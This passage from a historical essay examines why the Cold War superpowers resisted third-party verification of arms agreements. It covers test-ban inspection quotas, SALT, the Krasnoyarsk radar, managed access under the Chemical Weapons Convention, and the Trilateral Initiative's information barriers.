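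| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Raising the number of inspections from three to seven roughly doubles a cheat's risk of being caught. In practice inspectors would not choose sites at random, because satellite photographs and other intelligence would point to the likelier ones. But a team that reached the right valley might still fail to find the hole. Macmillan thought that even a few visits would create enough risk of detection, because weapons designers needed a series of tests to develop a warhead, and a series would arouse suspicion. The calculation partly supports him, since three inspections would have been a noticeable deterrent to a series of five tests but only a weak deterrent to a single test.

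Seven inspections would have been better than three, but it is hard to believe that either government's security depended on the difference. The essay calls both numbers arbitrary and blames American weapons designers, military chiefs and their friends in Congress, who opposed any treaty that would stop them from developing new warheads. Macmillan wrote in his diary in 1959 that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to go on testing indefinitely. Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate and doubted that he could get it for a treaty with fewer than seven inspections. In April 1963 Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections by assuring them that the Americans would agree, and that he now looked foolish.

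### The treaty without inspectors

A way to avoid the dispute over inspection had been proposed at the start of the talks. In November 1958 Senator Albert Gore, an adviser to the American delegation, suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, which existing national systems could detect. Jacobson and Stein report that the Eisenhower administration had considered and rejected a partial ban, in part because it thought Moscow wanted a complete one. Many State Department officials also wanted the world to see an international control system in operation, and the CIA thought a comprehensive ban would help to "open up" the Soviet Union. McCloy suggested a partial ban to Khrushchev in 1961, and the Western powers offered a draft in August 1962, but Moscow rejected both.

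American officials were still pessimistic in June 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, records that Averell Harriman, whom Kennedy was about to send to Moscow, was not optimistic about his mission. On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered a limited ban. Negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but created no control organisation and no right of inspection. Underground testing continued, at a higher average rate than all testing before the treaty.

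The CIA's hope of opening up the Soviet Union was close to what Khrushchev had accused the Americans of wanting. Underground tests were hard to identify, so this does not make the inspection demand a pretext. But Soviet officials had grounds for thinking that some people in Washington would have valued having inspectors in the country even if they were not needed to detect tests.

The Soviets were more concerned with secrecy than with whether inspectors were neutral. Moscow offered better terms whenever a proposal put fewer foreigners on Soviet soil, and it dropped its objection to neutral experts when they would be working in an office abroad. Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 mentioned precautions for inspection trips, such as curtained aircraft windows and a ban on cameras, which would not have helped against an inspector who was only biased. Soviet doubts about neutrality were probably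 sincere, and in 1961 they defeated the plan for a single Administrator. But they had little to do with the final deadlock, because under a quota the Americans would have chosen the inspection sites themselves.

The two sides never settled their remaining disagreement over inspections because powerful people in both governments wanted to keep testing, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was willing to risk more political support to overrule them. Secrecy does not fully explain this deadlock either. Once the Soviet government had agreed to admit two or three escorted teams a year, four more would have revealed little about the country, especially to an American government that was already photographing it from space.

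## Why each government kept the judgment of compliance for itself

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left each government to decide whether the others were obeying it. One provision forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris abroad, and in January 1965 debris from a Soviet explosion reached Japan. Washington asked for an explanation, and Moscow replied that the amount was insignificant. The Americans, whose own tests sometimes leaked, did not press the matter far. Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968), in *Arms Control Agreements*, thought such quiet exchanges might have been harder if an international organisation had already declared a violation. Their book began as research for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and compares designs for a body to verify disarmament.

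Each superpower wanted to be free to overlook a small breach and, even more, to act on a large one. A government that concludes its rival has cheated on a nuclear treaty may have to rearm or, at worst, go to war. No government will let others order it to do either, or make it wait while they deliberate. An outside verdict is therefore useless if governments ignore it and dangerous if they obey it. American officials had reasoned similarly when they insisted on the Security Council veto in 1945, a year before Baruch proposed to suspend it.

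### What happens after detection

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. The Geneva negotiators were then arguing about how to detect nuclear tests, and he thought they were neglecting what would follow detection. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already made the point that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The 1961 article added that a cheat might hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", a passage quoted by Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

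Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive military responses to a violation. A restorative response gives the injured country the forces it would have had without the treaty. The violator ends up no worse off than if it had never signed, so it has little to lose by cheating. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response goes further, for example through a military build-up that leaves the violator weaker than before.

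Some simple algebra shows why he worried so much about the response. Let G be what the cheat gains if it gets away with the violation and C the cost of punishment if it doesn't. The injured government detects the violation with probability p and, once it has done so, responds with probability q. Cheating pays on average when

pq < G/(G + C)

If the response is only restorative, C is zero and the right-hand side is 1, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. If the punishment does harm worth twice what the cheat hoped to gain, the right-hand side falls to one third. Suppose inspectors catch nine violations in ten but the injured government responds to only a third of those. The left-hand side is then 0.3, and cheating is still worthwhile. Perfect detection would only bring the cheat to the break-even point, while responding to half of the detected violations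 would deter it comfortably.

An international tribunal could make a response to a violation more or less likely. If the injured government had to wait for a ruling, a deadlocked council would make a response less likely. But a ruling from people with no stake in the quarrel might persuade voters and allies to support one. According to Roberts, Iklé expected international organisations to help sustain the will to punish a cheat, but also expected cheats to exploit those organisations' weaknesses. He also wanted evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", which a neutral body can supply more easily than a rival can. His article supports the view that the response matters most, but it does not show that governments must reach the verdict alone.

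He was also pessimistic about how governments would respond to violations if left to themselves. The injured country might not want to endanger other policies over a violation that had already happened, and the rest of the world would soon forget it. A formerly classified paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, similarly argued that after years of work on a treaty Washington would be very reluctant to abandon it, which made abrogation, the most drastic response, "an almost empty threat". If that is right, few findings of cheating lead to rearmament, let alone war, and the case for leaving every such finding to national governments rests on a rare event.

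### What an outside council might have decided

Wainhouse and colleagues asked what powers an international organisation should have once its inspectors found something wrong. The question had some practical basis, because the American and Soviet plans of 1962 for general and complete disarmament both included an International Disarmament Organization. The Soviet plan would have required the organisation's council to notify the Security Council of any infringement. Moscow had thus accepted an outside finding on paper, but hardly anyone expected the treaty to be concluded, and Moscow could still use its veto in the Security Council.

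The study found advantages in giving an organisation some authority over violations. Even the power to declare a violation would give governments firmer grounds for responding. Without it, a party that suspected cheating might have no recourse except to leave the treaty.

Giving a council the power to declare violations could damage the inspections themselves, because each superpower would want to control the council's membership, voting rules and chief administrator. The study predicted that Moscow would insist on a veto over verdicts. A loosely worded veto might also let a suspect block the collection of evidence. Wainhouse and colleagues concluded that it would be better to leave violations out of the treaty than to accept this risk. They also feared that officials at an inspected factory would cooperate less with inspectors whose reports might lead to a conviction. The Latin American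 nuclear-free-zone treaty of 1967 dealt with this by having its council order special inspections of suspected breaches, separate from the routine ones.

This objection is more practical than the claim that no state will let others send it to war, and it applies even when little is at stake. It does leave room for a panel that binds nobody, which might report that a suspicious silo contained a missile and let each government decide how to respond. Governments would keep their legal freedom but lose some political freedom, since a finding of "no violation" would undercut a president who wanted to rearm, and a finding of a violation would embarrass one who wanted to let the matter pass. They had reason to dislike such a panel, but its findings would have been of some use and would not have been dangerous.

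### Evidence that governments could not show

The best evidence of cheating was usually secret. Wainhouse and colleagues distinguished sharply between inspectors, who may look only at what a treaty specifies, and intelligence services, which may look at anything and whose methods the other side does not fully know. A government that is hiding something can plan around an inspection schedule more easily than around an agent or a listening post it does not know about. Intelligence might also reveal why a rival had cheated, which Wainhouse and colleagues thought could decide whether the injured country ignored the violation or abandoned the treaty.

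A government that had to prove its case before an international body would need evidence that foreigners found credible, and it might have to disclose how it got that evidence. If a Soviet official sat on the council, an American source would probably soon be lost. The study's plan for checking undeclared missile factories was meant to avoid this. Intelligence would stay with the government that had collected it. If that government decided to inspect, its team would visit the site without being told why and report back as if from a routine visit.

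This was a good reason for each government to make the first judgment itself, but a weaker reason to reject outside inspectors, because a government can pass a tip to a neutral team as easily as to its own. The study preferred national teams for surprise visits because they were better at keeping the destination secret, but it said foreign observers would be useful for proving a violation.

### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

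In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to or improving their strategic missiles and bombers. Each side would declare the factories that made these weapons and produce only enough to replace those it had lost, scrapped or fired in permitted tests. Wainhouse and colleagues worked out how many inspectors this would require. One or two per shift would live at each working factory, teams of two would watch old missiles being destroyed, and five to seven would attend each launch.

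These numbers are small beside the hundreds of specialists in the test-ban network. Johnson's plan failed even though its inspectors would have been American and Soviet, with no third-party inspectorate. Moscow rejected the inspections, and according to the appendix by Coe and Vaynman, a senior American official later admitted that the idea was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". Officials in Washington worried that Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads and the devices that helped the warheads get past missile defences. They concluded that inspecting such factories was not in the American interest, but that without such inspections they could not tell whether Moscow was complying.

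Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which had no inspectors. Its Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles for five years, at 1,054 on the American side and about 1,600 on the Soviet side. It also capped missile submarines at 44 for the United States and 62 for the Soviet Union. The limits now applied to launchers and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of missiles and factories. A missile can leave a factory in pieces and be hidden in a tunnel, but a silo takes a long time to dig, and a submarine hull is hard to hide during construction.

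Coe and Vaynman call SALT I a closed deal, meaning that outside monitoring alone could support it, and they credit spy satellites with making it possible. They date it to 1979, the year of SALT II, instead of 1972, which nearly doubles the gap between Johnson's offer and SALT I. The correct date matters because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, well before Johnson's offer, so satellites alone can't explain the change. By 1972 the satellites took better pictures and American officials trusted them more, but negotiators had also chosen limits that satellites could verify.

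The military balance had also shifted. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles. Satellites were probably the main reason Washington was persuaded, but numerical equality mattered more to Moscow.

SALT I limited only what satellites could count, so it put no limit on the number of warheads a missile could carry, and both sides went on to fit several to each. The number of warheads rose steeply even though the agreement held. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) reported that the United States still did not know whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads or at least fourteen.

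### The rule against interference

Satellites made national judgment workable because each government could collect its own evidence as well as decide what it showed. This depended on neither side interfering with the other's satellites. Moscow at first objected to them as it had to the U-2, but it dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. *Technology and politics*, another chapter of SIPRI's 1985 book, suggests that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. The Americans made the change easier by keeping quiet about theirs. No president publicly admitted that the United States was photographing Soviet territory from space until Jimmy Carter did in 1978.

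The ABM Treaty turned this tacit bargain into a rule by banning each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or hiding things from them. The negotiators defined obscure terms in great detail but never said what "national technical means" included. The Americans did not want to list their most sensitive systems, and an incomplete list might have left the omitted ones unprotected. American negotiators also believed that Moscow would reject any definition that legitimised US listening posts in other countries.

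During a test flight, a missile transmits radio signals, called telemetry, to its engineers. Foreign listeners could use these signals to estimate the missile's payload, which the 1979 SALT II treaty limited, and its accuracy, which the treaty did not. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except when this "impedes verification", and the vagueness of that rule caused trouble as Soviet engineers encrypted more and more of their signals. To show that a particular signal mattered, American officials would have had to explain what they could learn from it, which would have helped the Soviets hide it better. A neutral expert might have examined the data in confidence, but the treaty provided for none.

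### How the Standing Consultative Commission closed a question

The two governments took complaints about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had created. It normally met twice a year in Geneva, with one commissioner and advisers from each side. The meetings were private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. A commissioner would raise a concern, his counterpart would consult Moscow or Washington, and the reply might come in the same session or months later. The government that had complained then compared the reply with its own intelligence. It could accept the explanation, ask for more, or let its rival change the practice without admitting fault.

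The Carter administration described a typical case in a 1978 account to the Senate. In 1973 American analysts noticed that Soviet crews were digging silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the freeze on new launchers. When the American commissioner raised the matter, the Soviet side answered that they were underground posts for controlling missile launches. The Americans kept watching. As construction went on, the intelligence increasingly supported the Soviet explanation, and Washington closed the question early in 1977.

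The commission relayed the question about the silos and the answer, but never ruled on the matter. The United States reached its own verdict after about four years. The delay was tolerable because the silos could not move and satellites could observe them as often as necessary. An inspector could have settled the matter in an afternoon, but would have had to enter a site from which Soviet officers would fight a nuclear war.

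Moscow also complained that shelters over American missile silos, which protected construction work from the weather, blocked its satellites' view. The Americans maintained that the shelters were legitimate but eventually cut their size by about half. Because no tribunal was judging the case, they could make this concession without admitting wrongdoing.

Critics thought the process was too comfortable. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published in 1978, argued that Soviet negotiators had deliberately left key terms undefined because they were already developing weapons that would exploit the gaps. If so, more discussion would not solve the problem. Dewey later complained that Washington had taken serious violations to the commission "with minimal results" and that its records were closed even to Congress. Privacy helped diplomats back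 down, but senators could not tell whether the other side had done so.

### Three attempts to bring in outsiders

Most countries had no spy satellites and had to take the superpowers' word about each other's arsenals. In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed that the UN create an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. The agency would first interpret other countries' satellite images, then acquire its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. UN experts reported in 1981 that the plan was technically and legally feasible and would cost well under one per cent of the world's military spending.

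The Soviet Union opposed the agency and the United States would not support it. Neither had much to gain. At first the agency would have depended on countries with satellites for its pictures, and the two superpowers, which had the best pictures, had no intention of sharing them. Later it could have checked the accusations each superpower made against the other, or published information that both preferred to keep quiet, so they stood to lose their control over which facts became public. The argument about war and rearmament hardly applied to the agency, because it would have had no power to punish anyone.

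The second attempt concerned a yellow substance that refugees from Laos said aircraft had sprayed on their villages. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence that Soviet allies were using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Using them in war would have broken the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and if the Soviet Union had helped supply them, it would also have broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither treaty had inspectors, and a complaint under the convention would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

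The General Assembly had already asked the UN secretary-general to investigate, over Soviet opposition. The United States supported the inquiry, but Haig did not wait for its report. The governments of Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan refused to let in the UN experts, who interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan instead. In 1982 the experts concluded that they could not prove the allegations but could not dismiss all the circumstantial evidence. Meanwhile, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were building a case that the yellow spots on the leaves were the droppings of wild honeybees.

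The inquiry's failure supports the view that an outside body cannot reach a verdict without access to the site. The American accusation also failed. According to Roberts, it led many allies to conclude that Washington "could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight", and the damage still affected American claims about other countries twenty years later. Roberts is right that allies may find it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing anyone, but neutral investigators with access to the villages would have removed that excuse. If Meselson was right, they could also have kept Washington from making a mistaken accusation.

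By the late 1980s the superpowers had swapped positions on international verification. Gorbachev wrote in September 1987 that the UN should have a mechanism for wide-ranging international verification of arms agreements. In December 1988 the General Assembly voted to commission a study of the UN's role in verification. Only the United States voted against it. American officials held that the parties to each treaty should arrange their own verification. The experts' 1990 report was modest and recommended a data bank and exchanges among specialists, but no new inspectorate.

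Wainhouse and colleagues had explained 20 years earlier why the UN itself was an unpromising choice. Security Council decisions could be vetoed, the General Assembly was too large to supervise inspectors, and the great powers would demand more control than they had over either body. But the 1988 resolution only asked for a study. The United States voted against it while Soviet inspectors were visiting American missile bases, so the vote is hard to attribute to military secrecy. Gorbachev also risked little with his proposal, because the United States was likely to block it.

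### Accusations without an arbiter

In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations, including the encryption of telemetry. Moscow responded within days with a list of its own. Congress later required regular reports, and Paula DeSutter, who later headed the State Department's verification bureau, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that the United States is the only government to publish such assessments of other countries. Publishing them made the process more open than the commission had ever allowed, but the government judging compliance was still a party to the dispute.

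Some of the charges depended on technical questions that a neutral specialist might have settled. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. Moscow had already named its new type when it began testing the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. Whether the SS-25 was permitted depended partly on how much the SS-13 could lift. Each government used its own figure, and nobody had the authority to decide which was correct.

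American politicians cared less about such details than about what they implied. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican who had advised on the SALT talks, complained in 1983 that the debate over violations was "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia". He thought the real issue was how two decades of arms control had affected American military strength. People who wanted more weapons had a motive to find violations, and people who wanted to save the treaties had a motive to explain them away. A 1986 Gallup poll cited by Dewey found that 81 per cent of Americans thought Moscow had not lived up to SALT II. That May, Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, and in November it exceeded one of them.

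The INF Treaty provided for inspectors but did not appoint anyone to rule on whether a party had complied. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, one of the Soviet missile types the treaty banned, and the United States learned that Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them too. None of the three was a party to the treaty. DeSutter explains that whether the Soviet Union had violated it depended on whether the Soviets still "possessed" the missiles, so American officials looked for documents about when Moscow had given them away. In February 1991 the first Bush administration accused the Soviet government of negotiating in bad faith but left the question of possession open. Inspectors could not settle that question by counting missiles, because the two sides disagreed about what "possessed" meant.

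### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The most serious Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty was a radar about thirty storeys tall, built deep inland. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar at the border can warn of an attack, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors and easily destroyed if the fighting reaches it. A radar deep inland that looks across the country could help guide interceptors against incoming warheads, which might be a step towards the nationwide missile defence the treaty was meant to prevent.

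In the summer of 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to Dewey, it was 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced inwards across some 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. Satellites had missed it for about 18 months because nobody had thought to look there. Moscow said the station would track objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. American experts did not believe this, because the radar closely resembled known early-warning stations and pointed at the wrong part of the sky for most satellites.

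Four years of complaints, some made in the commission, failed to settle the matter. Moscow responded with charges against American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let three Democratic congressmen and a group of experts visit the site. The visitors thought the station was poorly suited to guiding interceptors, and the Reagan administration replied that its location violated the treaty whatever its purpose. Both points were reasonable, but because the congressmen belonged to the opposition party, their findings became another subject of dispute between Democrats and Republicans.

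In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet that it was an open violation of the ABM Treaty. Defenders of national judgment can fairly point out that the Soviets admitted this without a ruling from any tribunal. The United States had decided for itself that the radar was a violation, held to that judgment for six years and made clear that it would not conclude a START treaty while the radar stood. Gorbachev gave way because he wanted START, which made losing it, in Iklé's terms, a consequence that mattered to the violator.

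The method succeeded because Gorbachev needed a treaty that the Americans could withhold. His predecessors had faced the same American finding and kept building. A tribunal could not have forced them to stop either, but it might have corrected the Americans' fears about the radar's purpose. Later Soviet accounts indicate that it was an early-warning station to fill a gap in coverage towards the north-east, and that officials had put it inland because building on the remote, frozen coast would have cost far more. Putting it there was still a violation, but a much less frightening one than the start of a national missile defence, and engineers from a neutral country could probably have told the difference.

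## Where the superpowers did accept international inspectors

The superpowers refused third-party inspectors for their strategic forces, but they helped create international inspectorates for other purposes and eventually let international staff into some of their own plants and arsenals. If secrecy, doubts about neutrality and control of the verdict explain the refusals, these exceptions should have involved fewer secrets, more reliable inspectors or a verdict that mattered less.

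| Arrangement | What inspectors check | Who inspects | Who judges | What protects the nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards | Peaceful nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons | IAEA | IAEA Board of Governors | They are exempt |
| Voluntary offers | Civilian sites that the nuclear powers choose | IAEA | IAEA Board of Governors | They can withdraw sites and material |
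| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stocks and plants, and any other site on challenge | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A council and conference of members | The host can cover up unrelated secrets |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (not in force) | Signs of nuclear explosions | A sensor network and international inspectors | Member governments, separately and in a council | An inspection needs 30 of 51 votes |
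| Trilateral Initiative (never carried out) | Plutonium from weapons programmes | IAEA | IAEA | Instruments show only "pass" or "fail" |

### Safeguards for others and voluntary offers for themselves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. It does not require this of the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Washington and Moscow wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so they benefited from the inspections without having to admit inspectors themselves.

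Moscow's support for this system is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's claim that there were no neutral men. During the treaty talks, Soviet negotiators wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany and objected to leaving inspections to Euratom, the Western European countries' own nuclear agency. They evidently trusted international officials more than Western ones, at least for inspecting other countries.

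West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspection would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants too, except those of direct significance to national security. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980, and a narrower Soviet one followed in 1985.

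Diplomats call these agreements voluntary offers. Shea (2001) points out in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that a nuclear power chooses what to submit, and that the agency inspects only if it has the resources. In 1993 the United States submitted ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium. It could have taken them back at will, according to Shea's later article *The Trilateral Initiative*.

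The superpowers' voluntary offers to let the IAEA inspect some of their nuclear sites show that neither objected to international officials as such. The offers reveal little about their other objections, because the IAEA had little to judge. Each government excluded its secret sites and could lawfully make bombs from material the offer didn't cover.

The IAEA's record also gave governments some reason to doubt its competence. Chayes notes that Iraq evaded IAEA inspection before 1991, which damaged the agency's credibility and led it to seek wider powers. But she finds that the UN inspectors in Iraq just before the 2003 invasion were more accurate than American intelligence.

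### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test because it covers the superpowers' own weapons. It took effect in 1997, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They routinely inspect declared arsenals and chemical plants, and any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state.

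American officials had long wanted something similar. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*, written in the Nixon or Ford years and published by the U.S. State Department, called for mandatory inspection of suspected violations. An international group would screen out invalid complaints, but no single country could veto an inspection.

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that went further. The Christian Science Monitor described it as an "open invitation" to demand inspection "anywhere, anytime". Officials in Washington had argued over this clause, which would expose American military sites as well as Soviet ones. According to the U.S. Army, the draft promised unimpeded access to government-controlled sites. These would have included practically every factory in the Soviet Union but not most American chemical plants, because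 they were private.

Critics thought the clause might prevent any agreement, and a Soviet account in the Marxists Internet Archive said it was meant to. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say* reported that Moscow still wanted compliance with inspection requests to be "entirely voluntary". But in December 1987, the Federation of American Scientists reported that, contrary to expectations, the Soviets had accepted all the main parts of the 1984 verification scheme.

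Washington then retreated from its own proposal, as it had in the INF negotiations. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper opposing the treaty, the Heritage Foundation complained that the United States had dropped its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections in order to speed up the talks.

#### Managed access

The final treaty adopted a compromise called managed access. A host cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see. It may put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is not hiding chemical weapons.

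The host also gets time to prepare. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can take up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them in. The inspectors watch the site's exits while they wait.

Suppose a government suspects that a factory for stealth aircraft also makes nerve gas. The host country could cover the aircraft and still let inspectors sample the drains, because they can detect traces of chemical weapons without seeing the aircraft. Covering the aircraft would be much less useful if the inspectors had to examine the planes.

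The inspectors report facts, and a 41-member Executive Council considers whether the host has broken the treaty. The full conference of members can suspend a violator's rights and refer grave cases to the United Nations. No country has a veto in the Executive Council, but the permanent members of the UN Security Council have one if a case goes there.

#### The American exemptions

In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty. *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's critical review of the treaty's first two years, identified three exemptions in the law that weakened the treaty. The president could refuse a challenge inspection, no chemical sample could leave the country for analysis, and fewer companies would have to declare their work with dangerous chemicals. Negotiators had informally defined "low concentration" mixtures, which companies did not have to declare, as those below 30 per cent.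 Congress raised the limit to 80 per cent.

The U.S. Code lets the president deny an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The president may also reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's security or economic well-being, and no court may review that objection. The United States gave its president the power to refuse inspections after persuading other countries to accept them without a right of refusal.

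The Congressional Research Service (2002) said the provisions on refusals and samples were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets. Smithson found that the chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions and had strongly supported the treaty. The Clinton administration called the security exemption harmless because nobody would use it. Senator Pete Domenici replied that in that case it merely "opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". Chayes reported in 2006 that no president had used the security exemption, but that the ban on exporting samples was a major problem.

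American officials also made inspections difficult. On one early visit the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their escorts would neither lend them the right one nor let them buy it. The Americans refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. They privately admitted to Smithson that some of the agent had evaporated, so weighing would have shown that the official declaration was inaccurate. Russia and South Korea later repeated the American arguments against tagging and sampling weapons almost word for word.

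A foreign diplomat told Smithson that the escorts' attitude might have carried over from the inspections with the Soviet Union, when each side treated every visit as a contest. If so, the Americans trusted international inspectors no more than they had trusted Soviet ones.

Even so, the system worked. By mid-June 1999 the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons under international inspection. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the strongest test of managed access never took place.

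Both superpowers had decided to give up chemical weapons before they had to submit to the OPCW's judgment. American law required the army to destroy its stockpile whether or not the United States joined the treaty. An unfair finding could therefore have embarrassed Washington without depriving it of weapons it relied on. This probably did as much as managed access to make international inspection acceptable.

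### Sensors and votes in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 created much of what the negotiators of 1958 had wanted. It provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world to detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna collects the data and sends them to all members.

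In 1958 the two sides could not agree on who should staff the control posts for a nuclear test ban. Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the host country's own institutions generally run the monitoring stations, using equipment designed to show whether anyone has altered the data. The treaty organization in Vienna analyzes the data, but each member state makes the final judgment about the nature of an event.

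On-site inspections could begin only once the treaty was in force. Each would need the approval of at least 30 members of a 51-member council, which is more than a simple majority but less than two-thirds. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the host could use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The council would review the inspectors' report and consider whether anyone had broken the treaty.

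Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. The accuser therefore needs only eleven members not to vote against the inspection. The test-ban council must instead vote to approve an inspection, so the suspect can prevent one if 22 members do not vote for it, even if they only abstain.

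A government that feared a biased majority would prefer the test-ban rule. The rule also avoids the main defect of Khrushchev's troika, because neither superpower can block an inspection alone. But a great power with many friends and trading partners might well find 22 countries unwilling to vote against it.

The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Chayes explains that opponents doubted the system could detect tests below one kiloton and feared that an advanced nuclear power could use such tests to develop new weapons. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The sensors were running anyway, and they detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The nuclear powers have thus accepted international monitoring in practice, but not the inspections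 that would follow an ambiguous signal.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. *The role of Verification in International Relations* (Kifleyesus-Matschie, 2006) quotes an explanation that Washington accepted the lack of inspectors because it did not expect such weapons to enter modern arsenals. The Soviet Union nevertheless ran a large secret programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

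In the 1990s the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would have sent the inspectors and reported to its member governments. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not reliably catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

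The first part of this argument was stronger. A vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory can use the same equipment, and a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria and destroy them before inspectors arrive. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspection would have revealed much about legitimate work without greatly improving the chance of detecting weapons work.

The danger to commercial secrets was probably smaller than the drug companies claimed. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had disputed the yellow-rain accusations, told Chayes that the protocol would have exempted research facilities, and that patents and similar protections would usually cover a drug by the time it was in production. Chayes thinks Washington made a mistake, because it would have learned more from even imperfect inspection than from purely voluntary cooperation.

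### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to study how the agency could check plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons programmes. After the Cold War, both countries had far more of this material than they needed. If they let the agency check some of it, they could show other countries that it would never go back into weapons.

Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, explains that the voluntary offers were unsuitable because they let a government withdraw its material, whereas the new commitment was supposed to be permanent. Ordinary IAEA inspectors also take samples and measure everything they can, which would have revealed how the weapons worked. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries obtain nuclear weapons, so neither government could lawfully give these details to an international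 staff.

The three parties examined every measurement method they could think of. Each one could have revealed weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data, so they decided to use an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) defines this as a layer of electronics or software that hides the measurements and shows the inspector only whether an object has passed.

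#### How the barrier would have worked

An inspector would watch a sealed container enter a shielded measuring station. Inside, a detector would record the energies of the gamma rays from the container. Each form, or isotope, of plutonium gives off its own pattern of energies, so the detector could confirm that plutonium was present and measure the proportions of its isotopes. A second instrument would count neutrons that arrived in bursts, and a computer would use the count to calculate the plutonium's mass.

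The computer would then use the data to check whether plutonium was present, whether it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as American and Russian weapons plutonium does, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

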